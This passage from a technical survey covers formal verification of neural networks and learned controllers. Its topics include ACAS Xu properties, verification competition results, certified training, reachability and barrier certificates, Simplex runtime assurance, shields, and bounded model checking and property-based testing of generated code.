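Reluplex's main test case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early design stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. To save memory, researchers trained 45 networks to approximate the table. The networks take up less than 3 megabytes in total, and each covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are at the same height.

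Each network is small, with 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for the possible advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

Unlike an image classifier, these networks have inputs with physical meaning, so engineers could write down what the advice should be in a whole class of encounters. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these:

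| Property | Networks checked | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved on all 42 |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved on 1, refuted on 35 |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted |
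| Large vertical separation: the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time |

Each refutation came with a specific encounter that engineers could examine. The proofs cover infinitely many encounters, but each concerns a single piece of advice at one moment. They don't show that following the advice keeps two aircraft apart, which would require analysing the whole control loop.

The original runs took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. The competition still includes ACAS Xu, and now checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. That makes 186 problems, each with a time limit of 116 seconds.

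### What current verifiers can solve

The annual competition, VNN-COMP, gives every tool the same problems and hardware of equal cost. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams submitted tools in 2025 and one withdrew. The regular track had 16 benchmarks, and an extended track had 9 that fewer than half the participants had voted for. α,β-CROWN came first, solving 2,575 regular-track instances, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples. NeuralSAT solved 2,437 and PyRAT 2,092.

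In 2026 the regular track grew to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN won again and solved 3,164 of them, or 93.8%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The larger total doesn't measure progress since 2025, because the set of problems changed. These are some of the networks in the 2026 regular track:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values that vary | Property | Average time limit |
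|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | A sentence keeps its label when reworded | 20 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is suitable for a class of encounters | 116 seconds |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | An image keeps its label after small changes | 100 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | An image keeps its label after small changes | 100 seconds |
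| cGAN | 0.5–68 million | 5 | A generated image shows an obstacle at the requested distance | 17 minutes |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 values | An image keeps its label after small changes | 20 minutes |

Parameter counts are a poor guide to difficulty. The largest cGAN network is about 900 times the size of a vision transformer in the table, but only five numbers vary in its property. Most units are stable over a small region, so the verifier has little to split. In another benchmark, MetaRoom, networks with up to 7.4 million parameters identify objects in a room as the camera moves, but only by tiny amounts, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

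The 93.8% also depends on how the organisers and participants chose the problems. Nearly a third of the instances (1,080) come from safeNLP, whose networks are tiny. Even if α,β-CROWN solved all of those, it still solved 91% of the rest. Benchmarks entered the regular track only if at least half the participating teams voted for them, and teams have little reason to vote for problems their tools can't handle. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 benchmarks. But it left easy cases out of several of these, and for CIFAR-100 it removed every image that plain CROWN could verify.

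Ladner and colleagues also report results for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without any branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. SuperSimple ran without a GPU and did not handle every benchmark, so the lack of branching explains only part of the gap. Still, an engineer with modest equipment can expect to find many faults quickly, but proving that there are none takes a much more elaborate tool.

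Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108 solved instances, is itself a synthesised component. Its developers created it in two months using the coding agent Claude Code, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8. The competition recorded no incorrect answers from it, which is good evidence of its quality but does not prove that it is sound. Even a correct method can give a wrong answer if the tool ignores rounding errors.

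Many of the solved properties would be useful in practice. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft supplier, contributed networks that estimate how much longer a mechanical part will last. The properties for these networks include monotonicity and requirements that the estimate stay within an expected range when the inputs lie in given ranges. Another benchmark contains networks that predict where a database has stored a record. The property limits the prediction error for every key in a given interval, which is nearly a full specification of the network's task.

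Several benchmarks simplify the original system to make it verifiable, so a result for the simplified network does not apply to the original. The benchmark version of the object detector YOLO, for example, uses a much smaller network at its core and images of only 52 × 52 pixels.

### Training a network to be verifiable

An engineer who can retrain the network can make the proof easier by using *certified training*. Ordinary training lowers the error on individual examples. Certified training also computes bounds over a small region around each example, typically by interval propagation, and lowers the worst error those bounds allow. This favours weights for which simple bounds are tight.

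The two-unit network shows the cost. Suppose training reduces the weight on the first unit from 1 to 0.6:

```
y = 0.6·ReLU(z) − 2·ReLU(z − 0.5)
```

Interval propagation now gives an upper bound of 0.6 and proves the property without any lines or splits. But the network's largest output has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3, so it can no longer give the correct answer for any input where that answer is 0.5.

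The same thing happens in real classifiers. Ladner and colleagues give results for image classifiers trained by a recent method that combines two errors, one on the worst input that an attack can find in the region and one that the interval bounds allow. α,β-CROWN then tried to verify 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The permitted change applies to every colour value in the image, on a scale from 0 to 255:

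| Images, network and permitted change | Correct on original images | Proved correct for all permitted changes | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard width, 2 levels | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wide, 2 levels | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard width, 8 levels | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, standard width, 1 level | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Networks trained only for accuracy exceed 95% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Robustness to changes of 2 levels, which few people would notice, therefore lowers accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Robustness to changes of 8 levels lowers it by nearly 40, and the resulting classifier is wrong on 43% of unaltered images, which many applications could not accept.

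Timeouts can also make it unclear how robust a network is. On CIFAR-10 with changes of 2 levels, the verifier proves a smaller share of images robust for the wide network than for the standard one. But if every image that timed out on the wide network were robust, its true share would be 74.6%, compared with at most 72.6% for the standard network, so the verifier's results don't establish which is more robust. Across six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts timed out, using about 35 days of running time.

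Certified training helps only when an engineer is free to change the network. If the network comes from another company, or its accuracy is already barely sufficient, the engineer has to work with the existing weights.

### Splitting the work across GPUs

Memory limits the size of the networks a verifier can handle, because the standard tools keep all the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds on one GPU. The weights of one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units take about 4 gigabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two methods for training large models across several GPUs and tested both on two GPUs.

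*Tensor parallelism* divides both the weights and the bound coefficients between the GPUs. On a network with one layer divided this way, peak memory per GPU fell from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. To limit communication between the GPUs, Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval propagation for some inner layers, which made the bounds on the six-layer network very loose. The bounds remained sound but would be of little use for proving anything about a deep network.

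The other method, *fully sharded data parallelism*, splits only the stored weights across GPUs and briefly reassembles each layer for its part of the calculation. Its bounds were bit-for-bit identical to those from a single GPU. On networks with very wide layers, peak memory fell by 34 to 39%.

Those savings disappeared with branch-and-bound, which needs a separate set of slopes for every case it is considering. For a six-layer network that recognises handwritten digits, the weights took up 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes. On a larger image classifier, dividing the weights increased peak memory from 4,611 to 4,642 megabytes per GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes. More memory would let a verifier hold more cases at once, but the number of cases can still double with every unstable unit.

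### Transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, a type of network whose main operation, *attention*, is much harder to bound than a ReLU unit. The network divides its input into tokens, such as parts of words or patches of an image. For each pair of tokens, attention multiplies two sets of numbers computed from the input, then uses exponentials and a division to turn the results into weights. It then multiplies those weights by other numbers computed from the input.

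Splitting a ReLU unit into two cases makes it exactly linear in each, but splitting a product only narrows the ranges of its factors. If p lies between −1 and 1, then p × p lies between 0 and 1, but a method that treats the two factors as independent gives a range of −1 to 1. Attention contains many such products, and errors in their bounds carry over to the next layer.

The number of pairs also grows with the square of the input length. The vision transformers in the competition cut an image into 4 or 16 patches, so each layer compares at most a few hundred pairs. A prompt of 10,000 tokens gives about 50 million pairs in each attention unit of each layer, even though each token is compared only with itself and earlier ones. Bollig also covers a theoretical limit for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. For inputs of unlimited length, no algorithm can decide in general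 whether such a network accepts at least one sequence.

The competition's two vision transformers have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. To make verification feasible, their developers reduced the number of layers and attention units and replaced one standard operation with a simpler one. The property to be verified is that a small photograph keeps its label when no colour value changes by more than 1 level out of 255. The networks label only about 60% of unaltered photographs correctly. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran branch-and-bound on the network with 0.3 megabytes of weights, the method needed about 1 gigabyte of memory for just 78 cases. A language model with 8 billion parameters is about 100,000 times as large as these networks.

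Transformer layers also appear in some larger networks in the competition. The cGAN family includes vision transformers, and a controller for taxiing aircraft has 203,000 parameters. However, only five input values can vary in the cGAN properties, and only four in the controller's.

In 2021, Gregory Bonaert and colleagues at ETH Zurich verified deeper transformers, with up to 12 layers, that classify text as positive or negative. They proved robustness properties for small changes to the numbers that represent a word. They also verified classifiers against replacing words with synonyms. A 20-word sentence with five choices for each word has about 95 trillion versions, and a verifier can cover all of them by enclosing each word's choices in one region. In September 2026, the developers of NeuralSAT proposed ZonoGPT, an over-approximation intended for large GPT-style models.

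safeNLP takes a different approach and leaves the language model out of the proof. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a separate network with 128 hidden units classifies them. One version recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and another recognises medical questions. The developers reworded each sentence in several ways, drew the smallest box around the resulting points, and asked verifiers to prove that every point in the box gets the right label. The proof covers only the small classifier. The language model may turn a new rewording into a point outside the box, and the theorem then does not apply. Points inside the box may also correspond to sentences with a different meaning.

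Many of the properties people want from language models have no suitable input region. "Never helps anyone build a weapon" applies to every possible prompt, and bounds over a region that large would be too loose to prove anything. Listing the prompts is also impossible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens. A verifier would also need a formal definition of "dangerous answer", and, as with "pedestrian", none exists. Verifiers can prove properties over a whole input space if it is small enough, as in a competition benchmark for control systems with two to six inputs. For large classifiers, engineers can use randomised smoothing, which replaces the proof with a statistical bound but still needs a numerical definition of which inputs count as close.

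## Proving or enforcing safety when the component runs in a control loop

Each proof about ACAS Xu covers one piece of advice at one moment. Once the aircraft follows the advice, its new position becomes part of the network's next input. Engineers call the equipment under control the *plant*, and its *state* is the list of numbers, such as position and speed, that determines what it can do next. Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, note that the specification for a control loop usually concerns the plant's state rather than the network's output. Proving such a specification therefore requires an environment model that includes the plant's physics.

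Take a plant whose state is a single number x:

```
x' = 0.8·x + u + w
```

Here x' is the value of x one step later, u is the network's output, and w is a disturbance such as wind. The system is safe while x stays between −1 and 1. Suppose a network verifier has proved that u always lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

That bound alone does not show that the system is safe, because safety also depends on the plant. If the factor were 1.1 instead of 0.8 and the network kept returning 0.1, x would go from 0.5 to 0.65, 0.815, 0.997 and then 1.196, even with no disturbance. The system would become unsafe even though every output was within the proved limits.

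A system can also be within its limits now but already unable to avoid violating them. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. They call a state safe only if the controller can keep the system within its limits from then on.

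### Reachability analysis

*Reachability analysis* computes a set that contains every state the plant can be in after one step, then after two, and so on up to a time limit. Each round has four parts:

1. Enclose the current states in a set, such as a range for each variable.
2. Use a network verifier to bound the outputs over that set.
3. Pass the states, outputs and disturbances through the plant model to get a set that contains every possible next state.
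4. Check that this set contains no unsafe state, then start the next round from it.

If differential equations describe the plant, part 3 must also cover the moments between two control steps.

In the example, if |x| is at most r now, then one step later it is at most 0.8r + 0.1 plus the largest disturbance. Starting from x = 0, this gives:

| Steps | Limit on \|x\| with w = 0 | Limit on \|x\| with \|w\| ≤ 0.15 |
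|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.450 |
| 4 | 0.295 | 0.738 |
| 7 | 0.395 | 0.988 |
| 8 | 0.416 | 1.040 |

With the disturbance, the analysis proves safety for seven steps and no longer. Most reachability results are of this bounded kind.

The computed sets are usually over-approximations, and the error from each step carries into the next. Suppose the plant's next state is x' = 1.2x + u and the network computes u = −0.5x. Then x' = 0.7x, so x shrinks towards 0. An analysis that keeps separate ranges for x and u ignores the fact that u always has the opposite sign to x. Starting from |x| ≤ 0.1 and |u| ≤ 0.05, it gives |x'| ≤ 0.17. After ten steps its bound on |x| is about 20, while the true bound is about 0.003.

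Tools limit this growth by bounding u with linear formulas in x, as CROWN does, so that the two terms partly cancel. They also split the starting set into smaller boxes, as network verifiers do with an input region.

### Invariant sets and barrier certificates

To prove safety for all time, an engineer can look for an *invariant set*, which contains the starting states, contains no unsafe state, and which no step can leave. It does the same job as a loop invariant in a program. For the set |x| ≤ r to be invariant, the largest next value must not exceed r:

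```
0.8·r + 0.1 + W ≤ r,   so   r ≥ (0.1 + W) / 0.2
```

W is the largest disturbance. When W = 0, r can be 0.5, and a system that starts with |x| ≤ 0.5 stays there forever. When W = 0.15, the smallest invariant interval is |x| ≤ 1.25, which includes unsafe states, so the proof fails.

The system may still be safe. The proof allows for the network returning 0.1 at every step, but a reasonable controller pushes x back towards 0. Suppose a verifier can also prove that u is at most 0.05 whenever x is at least 0.9375, and at least -0.05 whenever x is at most -0.9375. When x is below 0.9375, its next value is at most 0.75 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1. When x is between 0.9375 and 1, its next value is at most 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 1. The same argument applies to negative x, so the whole safe set is invariant and the proof succeeds with the same disturbance.

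For a plant with several variables, engineers often describe the invariant set with a function B, called a *barrier certificate*. It must meet three conditions:

- B is at most 0 on every starting state;
- B is above 0 on every unsafe state;
- if B is at most 0 now, it is at most 0 after the next step, whatever the disturbance.

For the undisturbed example, B = x² − 0.25 works.

In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues use an invariant to prove that a car steered by a neural network never leaves a road 6 metres wide. The crosswind changes by at most 1 unit per step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25 metres. If the car kept drifting sideways at the same rate, its next position would be twice its current position minus its previous one. Adding the network's steering gives the predicted position. Marabou, a network verifier, proves that whenever the last two sensor readings are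 within 3.25 metres of the centre, the position predicted from them is less than 1.25 metres from the centre. Sensor errors can add up to 0.75 metres to that distance and the wind up to 1 metre, so one step later the car is less than 3 metres from the centre and still on the road. An induction in the theorem prover Agda extends this to every later step.

The theorem prover Agda does not check the answer from the neural network verifier Marabou. According to *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026), the trusted base includes both the network verifiers and Vehicle, the tool that translates between them and the prover.

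### Learned certificates

When engineers can't guess a suitable B, they can train a second network to serve as one. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) uses the same counterexample-guided loop as program synthesis. A learner fits B to sampled states, and a solver searches the whole state space for a state where B violates a condition. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the certificate is valid, even if the network was poorly trained. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model proposes the certificate, and a solver or Lean checks it.

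Some solvers, such as dReal, handle formulas with functions such as sines by allowing a small numerical tolerance. If dReal finds no counterexample, the condition holds. *LLM2Cert* explains that if dReal reports a possible counterexample, only a slightly weakened version of the problem is known to have a solution. The counterexample may therefore not be real. The interval |x| ≤ 0.5 can trigger such a false alarm because its largest next value is exactly 0.5, which leaves no margin. From |x| ≤ 0.6, the next value is at most 0.58, so a solver with a tolerance of 0.001 can confirm that the interval is invariant.

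For a plant in continuous time, the third condition concerns B's rate of change, which is undefined at the kinks when B is a ReLU network. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition that holds exactly when such a certificate is correct, so a solver can prove a certificate incorrect as well as correct. If a certificate is incorrect, the engineer needs another one, but the plant may still be safe.

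*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes another way to check a certificate, by testing it on a grid of states. If B can change only slowly with distance, meeting the certificate's conditions with enough margin at every grid point ensures that they also hold between the points. With 200 points per variable, two variables need 40,000 checks, but twelve need about 4 × 10²⁷. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, a review by Fink, Adiego and colleagues for the particle physics laboratory, describes certificates for large nonlinear networks as an open research problem.

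### What tools can prove about neural controllers

The yearly competition ARCH-COMP has a category for systems controlled by neural networks. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers 12 benchmarks and five tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach and NNV. The first four were run on the same benchmarks in 2026, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reports essentially unchanged verdicts. Some analyses were faster, including one JuliaReach proof for a double pendulum, which took 14 minutes instead of 40.

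These six benchmarks show the range of results in 2026:

| Benchmark | State variables | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | Keep a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car ahead brakes | All four tools proved it |
| Single pendulum | 2 | Keep the angle in range from 0.5 to 1 second | Three tools proved it, and immrax refuted a different version |
| Quadrotor | 12 | Settle at a set altitude within 5 seconds | CORA proved it in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
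| Airplane | 12 | Keep its angles and sideways position within limits for 2 seconds | Three tools found violations |
| Cart and pole | 4 | Balance the pole within 8 seconds and hold it for 2 more | CORA proved it for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Stay below a speed limit that depends on distance, for 40 seconds | No tool proved it for the full starting set |

The number of variables doesn't predict how hard a proof will be. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering 10 seconds of motion passes through the network 500 times, and the error can grow each time. CORA succeeded only after shrinking each variable's starting range to 40% of its original width, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. On the docking problem, CORA's reachable set grew rapidly, although its simulations looked stable. JuliaReach proved the docking requirement only after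 halving the range of starting velocities.

The controllers are also small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, while verifiers of isolated networks handle some with over a hundred million parameters. Training can make controllers easier to verify, as it did for image classifiers. In a robot navigation benchmark, CORA took 412 seconds on a conventionally trained controller and 2.3 seconds on one trained on sets of states instead of single points.

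One benchmark places a system related to ACAS Xu in a control loop, where it advises pilots to climb or descend. The specification requires the aircraft to stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for every acceleration the pilot may choose in response. The tools simplified the problem by following one of two fixed rules, choosing at every step either the middle acceleration or the one that brought the aircraft closest. CORA and CROWN-Reach found violations for three of the four starting climb rates, which refutes the full requirement because one unsafe sequence of choices is enough. For the remaining climb rate, both tools proved safety under each fixed rule, but the proofs don't cover a pilot who mixes the options.

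The verdict on the pendulum depends on the environment model. The benchmark's controller reads the state every 0.05 seconds and holds its output constant between readings. immrax can model only a controller that reacts continuously, and in that model the pendulum doesn't reach its permitted range in time. Both verdicts can be right, but an engineer needs the one whose model matches the installed controller.

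### A verified backup

Engineers can also prevent a learned controller from causing harm without proving that it is safe. Where full verification is infeasible, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends doing this with the *Simplex architecture* of Lui Sha and colleagues. The learned controller normally runs the plant, and a switch hands control to a simpler backup when continuing could become unsafe.

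The unproved controller can be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than 10 seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

A guarantee of this kind needs proofs about three things:

- **The backup.** From every state in some chosen set, it keeps the plant safe from then on.
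- **The switch.** It hands over before any command from the learned controller can take the plant out of that set, under every disturbance in the model.
- **The timing.** The measurement, the check and the handover finish before it is too late, or the proof allows for their delay.

Developers don't have to prove anything about the learned controller's commands, and they can retrain the controller without repeating the proof. They still have to isolate it so that a crash or an endless loop can't stop the switch.

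This method works on the example for which the invariant proof failed. If the backup sets u to 0, then from any state with |x| ≤ 1, the next value has magnitude at most 0.8 + 0.15 = 0.95. The switch accepts the network's output only if |0.8x + u| ≤ 0.85, which leaves room for the disturbance of 0.15. The system therefore stays safe whatever the network returns. If the network's outputs stay within ±0.1, the switch can intervene only when |x| exceeds 0.9375.

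Checking only the next state works here because the backup can recover from every safe state. But a heavy vehicle can't stop immediately, so by the time its next state is unsafe, it may be too late to brake. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 40 metres to stop, so the switch has to act at least that far from the wall.

For complicated plants, it is hard to prove in advance that the backup controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that doesn't require this proof. At each step, an unverified backup planner takes the learned controller's command and adds further commands that should leave the plant permanently safe, for instance by parking a car. A trusted module checks the whole sequence against the plant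 model. If the sequence is safe, the module stores it and carries out its first command. Otherwise, the module continues with the last sequence it approved. Since the module starts with a safe sequence and replaces it only with another safe sequence, it always has one available.

Mehmood and colleagues tested this in simulation on F-16 aircraft that neural networks directed across a circle. Two aircraft collided when the networks ran without the checks, but with them all 15 aircraft crossed and stayed 1,500 feet apart. The aircraft took less direct routes with the checks, moving round one another like cars at a roundabout.

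A module that rejected every new command would also be safe, but it would make the learned controller useless. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the backup in the original Simplex design stays in control permanently after a switch, so one unnecessary alarm can keep the learned controller out of use for the rest of the mission. Phan and colleagues retrain the neural network and let it take back control.

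### Shields

A *shield* removes unsafe actions from a learning agent's choices. It usually relies on a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. A program uses this model to compute the risk that each action will lead to a safety violation, and the shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold.

In an invented example, a robot earns 100 points for reaching a goal, minus 1 for each step, and scores 0 if it slips into lava. A six-step route has a 2% risk of slipping, and a ten-step detour has none. The short route averages 0.98 × 94 = 92.1 points, and the detour earns 90. A shield with a 1% risk threshold forces the robot to take the detour, which lowers its average score by 2.1 points, or about 2%.

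Blocking can also help an agent learn. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained shielded agents in a grid world with lava, using risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, and compared them with an unshielded agent. The shielded agents earned high rewards early and had few violations. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. The thresholds apply to each action, so the risk over a whole run can be much higher. If 100 decisions each carried an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one violation would be about 63%.

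The action a shield substitutes for a blocked one affects how well the system performs. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) reports that common shields pick a random safe action or use a fixed backup, without considering later performance. Simulating the safe options a few steps ahead can be enough to find the best path in a grid world.

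Engineers often don't know the probabilities and have to estimate them. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a range for each probability from recorded data and assumes the worst value in it. The actions that the shield allows then also meet the safety threshold in the real environment, with a stated confidence. This makes the shield more cautious. If an action never failed in 200 recorded attempts, the 95% confidence bound on its failure rate is still about 1.5%, so a shield with a 1% threshold would block it. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the restrictions loosen as the agent gathers more data.

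Updating the shield can disrupt the agent. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the first update came after 1,000 episodes, and rewards dropped because the new shield allowed different actions. The rewards recovered as the agent adapted.

### A wrong model or a late switch

The switch in the one-variable example relies on disturbances of at most 0.15. If x is 1 and a disturbance of 0.25 arrives, the backup sets u to 0 as designed, but x still becomes 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05. An error in the model of the plant has the same effect. If the true factor is 0.9 instead of 0.8, a permitted disturbance of 0.15 takes x from 1 to 1.05.

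Suppose the model is right but the switch receives each measurement one step late. Let x be 0.9, with the network returning 0.1 and the disturbance at 0.15. The next value is 0.72 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.97. The switch still has the old reading of 0.9, so it computes 0.72 + 0.1 = 0.82, which is below 0.85, and accepts another output of 0.1. Because the switch applied a correct rule to an outdated state, the value after that is 0.776 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.026, which is outside the safe set.

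Engineers can protect against model errors by proving safety for a wider range of plants and disturbances. With u at 0, the backup can tolerate disturbances up to 0.2. To guarantee safety against disturbances of that size, the switch must require |0.8x + u| ≤ 0.8, so it may have to intervene once |x| exceeds 0.875 instead of 0.9375. Withstanding a gust of 0.25 requires a stronger backup that sets u to −0.05 or lower when x is 1. Slow computation is easier to handle in Black-Box Simplex. If a check takes too long, the module abandons it and follows the sequence it has already approved, so the delay reduces performance but not safety.

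## Bounded search and sampling when a full proof is impractical

When nobody can find the invariant that a loop proof needs, or a network is too large for any verifier, an engineer can search part of the component's behaviour exhaustively, or sample the behaviour and work out what the sample implies about the rest. These semi-formal methods depend on the specification as much as a proof does.

### Every run up to a fixed length

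*Bounded model checking* replaces each loop with k copies of its body, then turns the resulting program into a logical formula that is true of any run that breaks the specification. A solver either finds such a run, which is a counterexample, or proves that none exists.

Suppose the loop that adds up sensor readings kept its total in a 16-bit integer, whose largest value is 32,767. With k = 32, the total is at most 32,000, so the solver proves that no run overflows. With k = 33, it can return an array of 33 readings of 1000 as a counterexample.

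A tool can detect runs that the bound leaves out by adding an *unwinding assertion*, which fails if any permitted run needs more than k steps. If the assertion holds, the bounded proof covers every permitted run. For this loop, it holds only if the engineer also assumes that n is at most k, so the limit becomes part of the precondition instead of a tool setting.

Engineers write such assumptions in a *harness*, a short program that creates arbitrary inputs, restricts them, calls the function and asserts the property. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,005 harnesses, most apparently written by people, from 24 open-source C and Rust projects. Of these, 63% restrict the inputs, 54% set a loop bound, and 31.2% replace some of the functions that the code calls with simplified models. The largest bound in a harness is typically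 2. All 24 projects use unwinding assertions, so the behaviour that a successful check misses is mostly excluded by the input restrictions and the function models, which a reader has to inspect to find it.

In the study, 1,946 of the harnesses ran without any violation, with a median time of under a second. That doesn't measure how many bugs the method finds, since developers who run these checks regularly will already have fixed what the checks revealed. Some of the successful checks also established very little. Kolyakov and colleagues found specification errors in 35 harnesses, including this assertion from s2n-tls, a library for encrypted connections:

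```c
assert((hi << 8) | lo == *dest);
```

A developer wrote an assertion to check that two bytes, hi and lo, combine to give the stored value. But C evaluates "==" before "|", so the assertion passes whenever hi is not 0, whatever the stored value is. In another project, a faulty condition excluded every input from one of the proofs, so that proof passed without checking anything.

Bounded model checkers can check for memory errors and overflow without a contract, which makes them convenient for generated code. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of work with that model checker, describes its use on FormAI, a collection of thousands of C programs written by various language models. The rate of security-relevant defects varied widely with the model and the prompt. The defects resembled those in human code, such as buffer overflows, unchecked arithmetic and misused pointers. The checks covered executions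 only up to a fixed bound and did not test whether a program met the requirements in the prompt.

A reported violation is not always a defect in the generated code. *Decalage* (2026) applied ESBMC to C++ functions from four small language models. In the first round, ESBMC reported 123 violations, 96 of them located in its own simplified models of the C++ library. The study set these 96 aside without inspecting them individually, so the generated code may have misused the library in some of them. The other 27 were in the generated code and included multiplication overflows and invalid memory accesses. ESBMC could not process some functions, often because they used parts of the library that its models lack.

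### Paths and generated inputs

*Symbolic execution* follows one path through the program at a time, with symbols in place of input values. It records the conditions an input must meet to follow that path, then uses a solver to check whether any such input violates the specification. The absolute-value function has two paths, and on the path where x is negative, the solver can immediately return the only failing input, −2,147,483,648.

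A successful check of a path covers every input that follows it, but programs can have too many paths to explore. Thirty independent "if" statements give more than a billion paths, and a loop adds one for every possible number of repetitions. Tools therefore usually stop at a time limit. When the program calls code that the tool can't analyse, such as the operating system, the tool may continue with one concrete value and leave the others unchecked. A partial search can still be useful. In 2008, the symbolic execution tool KLEE found ten fatal errors in Coreutils, the standard Unix command-line programs, including three that had gone undetected for 15 years.

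In *property-based testing*, which doesn't need a solver, a generator produces random valid inputs and an *oracle* checks each output against a property such as "ordered and a permutation of the input". If an input fails, the testing library reduces it to a smaller one that still fails. Hypothesis, a popular library for Python, tries 100 inputs by default. If a fault affects 1% of generated inputs, 100 independent inputs miss it 37% of the time.

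Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, had a coding agent write property-based tests for ten established programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the compilers GCC and Clang. They filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated other people's reports. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the remaining 136 and rejected 3. Most of the bugs were wrong results, which a tool that looks only for crashes would miss. On the two compilers, the agent's tests found 4 crashes but missed the 23 found by MetaMut and the 4 found by GrayC, both specialised tools. Because all ten programs are mature, we cannot infer from these results how many bugs the method would find in newly generated code.

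For generated code, the main danger is the source of the property being checked. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) describes how a language model that writes tests from faulty code may treat the fault as intended and assert it, so that the tests pass because of the bug. Naziri and colleagues found the properties for 78% of their tests in the programs' documentation, but a newly generated function may have no documentation apart from the prompt.

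The three methods leave out different things, even when the specification is right:

| Method | What a clean result covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded model checking | Every run within the bound that the harness permits | Longer runs, excluded inputs, and real behaviour missing from the function models |
| Symbolic execution | Every input on the explored paths | Unexplored paths, and other results from code the tool couldn't analyse |
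| Property-based testing | The inputs it tried | All other inputs |

### From a clean test to a failure rate

If the test inputs are a random sample of those the component will receive in use, a clean result also limits the failure rate. Let p be the fraction of inputs on which the component fails. The chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% limit, the engineer rules out every value of p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest value left satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so the limit is:

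```
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

For large n this is close to 3/n, which gives a quick way to check the figures:

| Trials, all without failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
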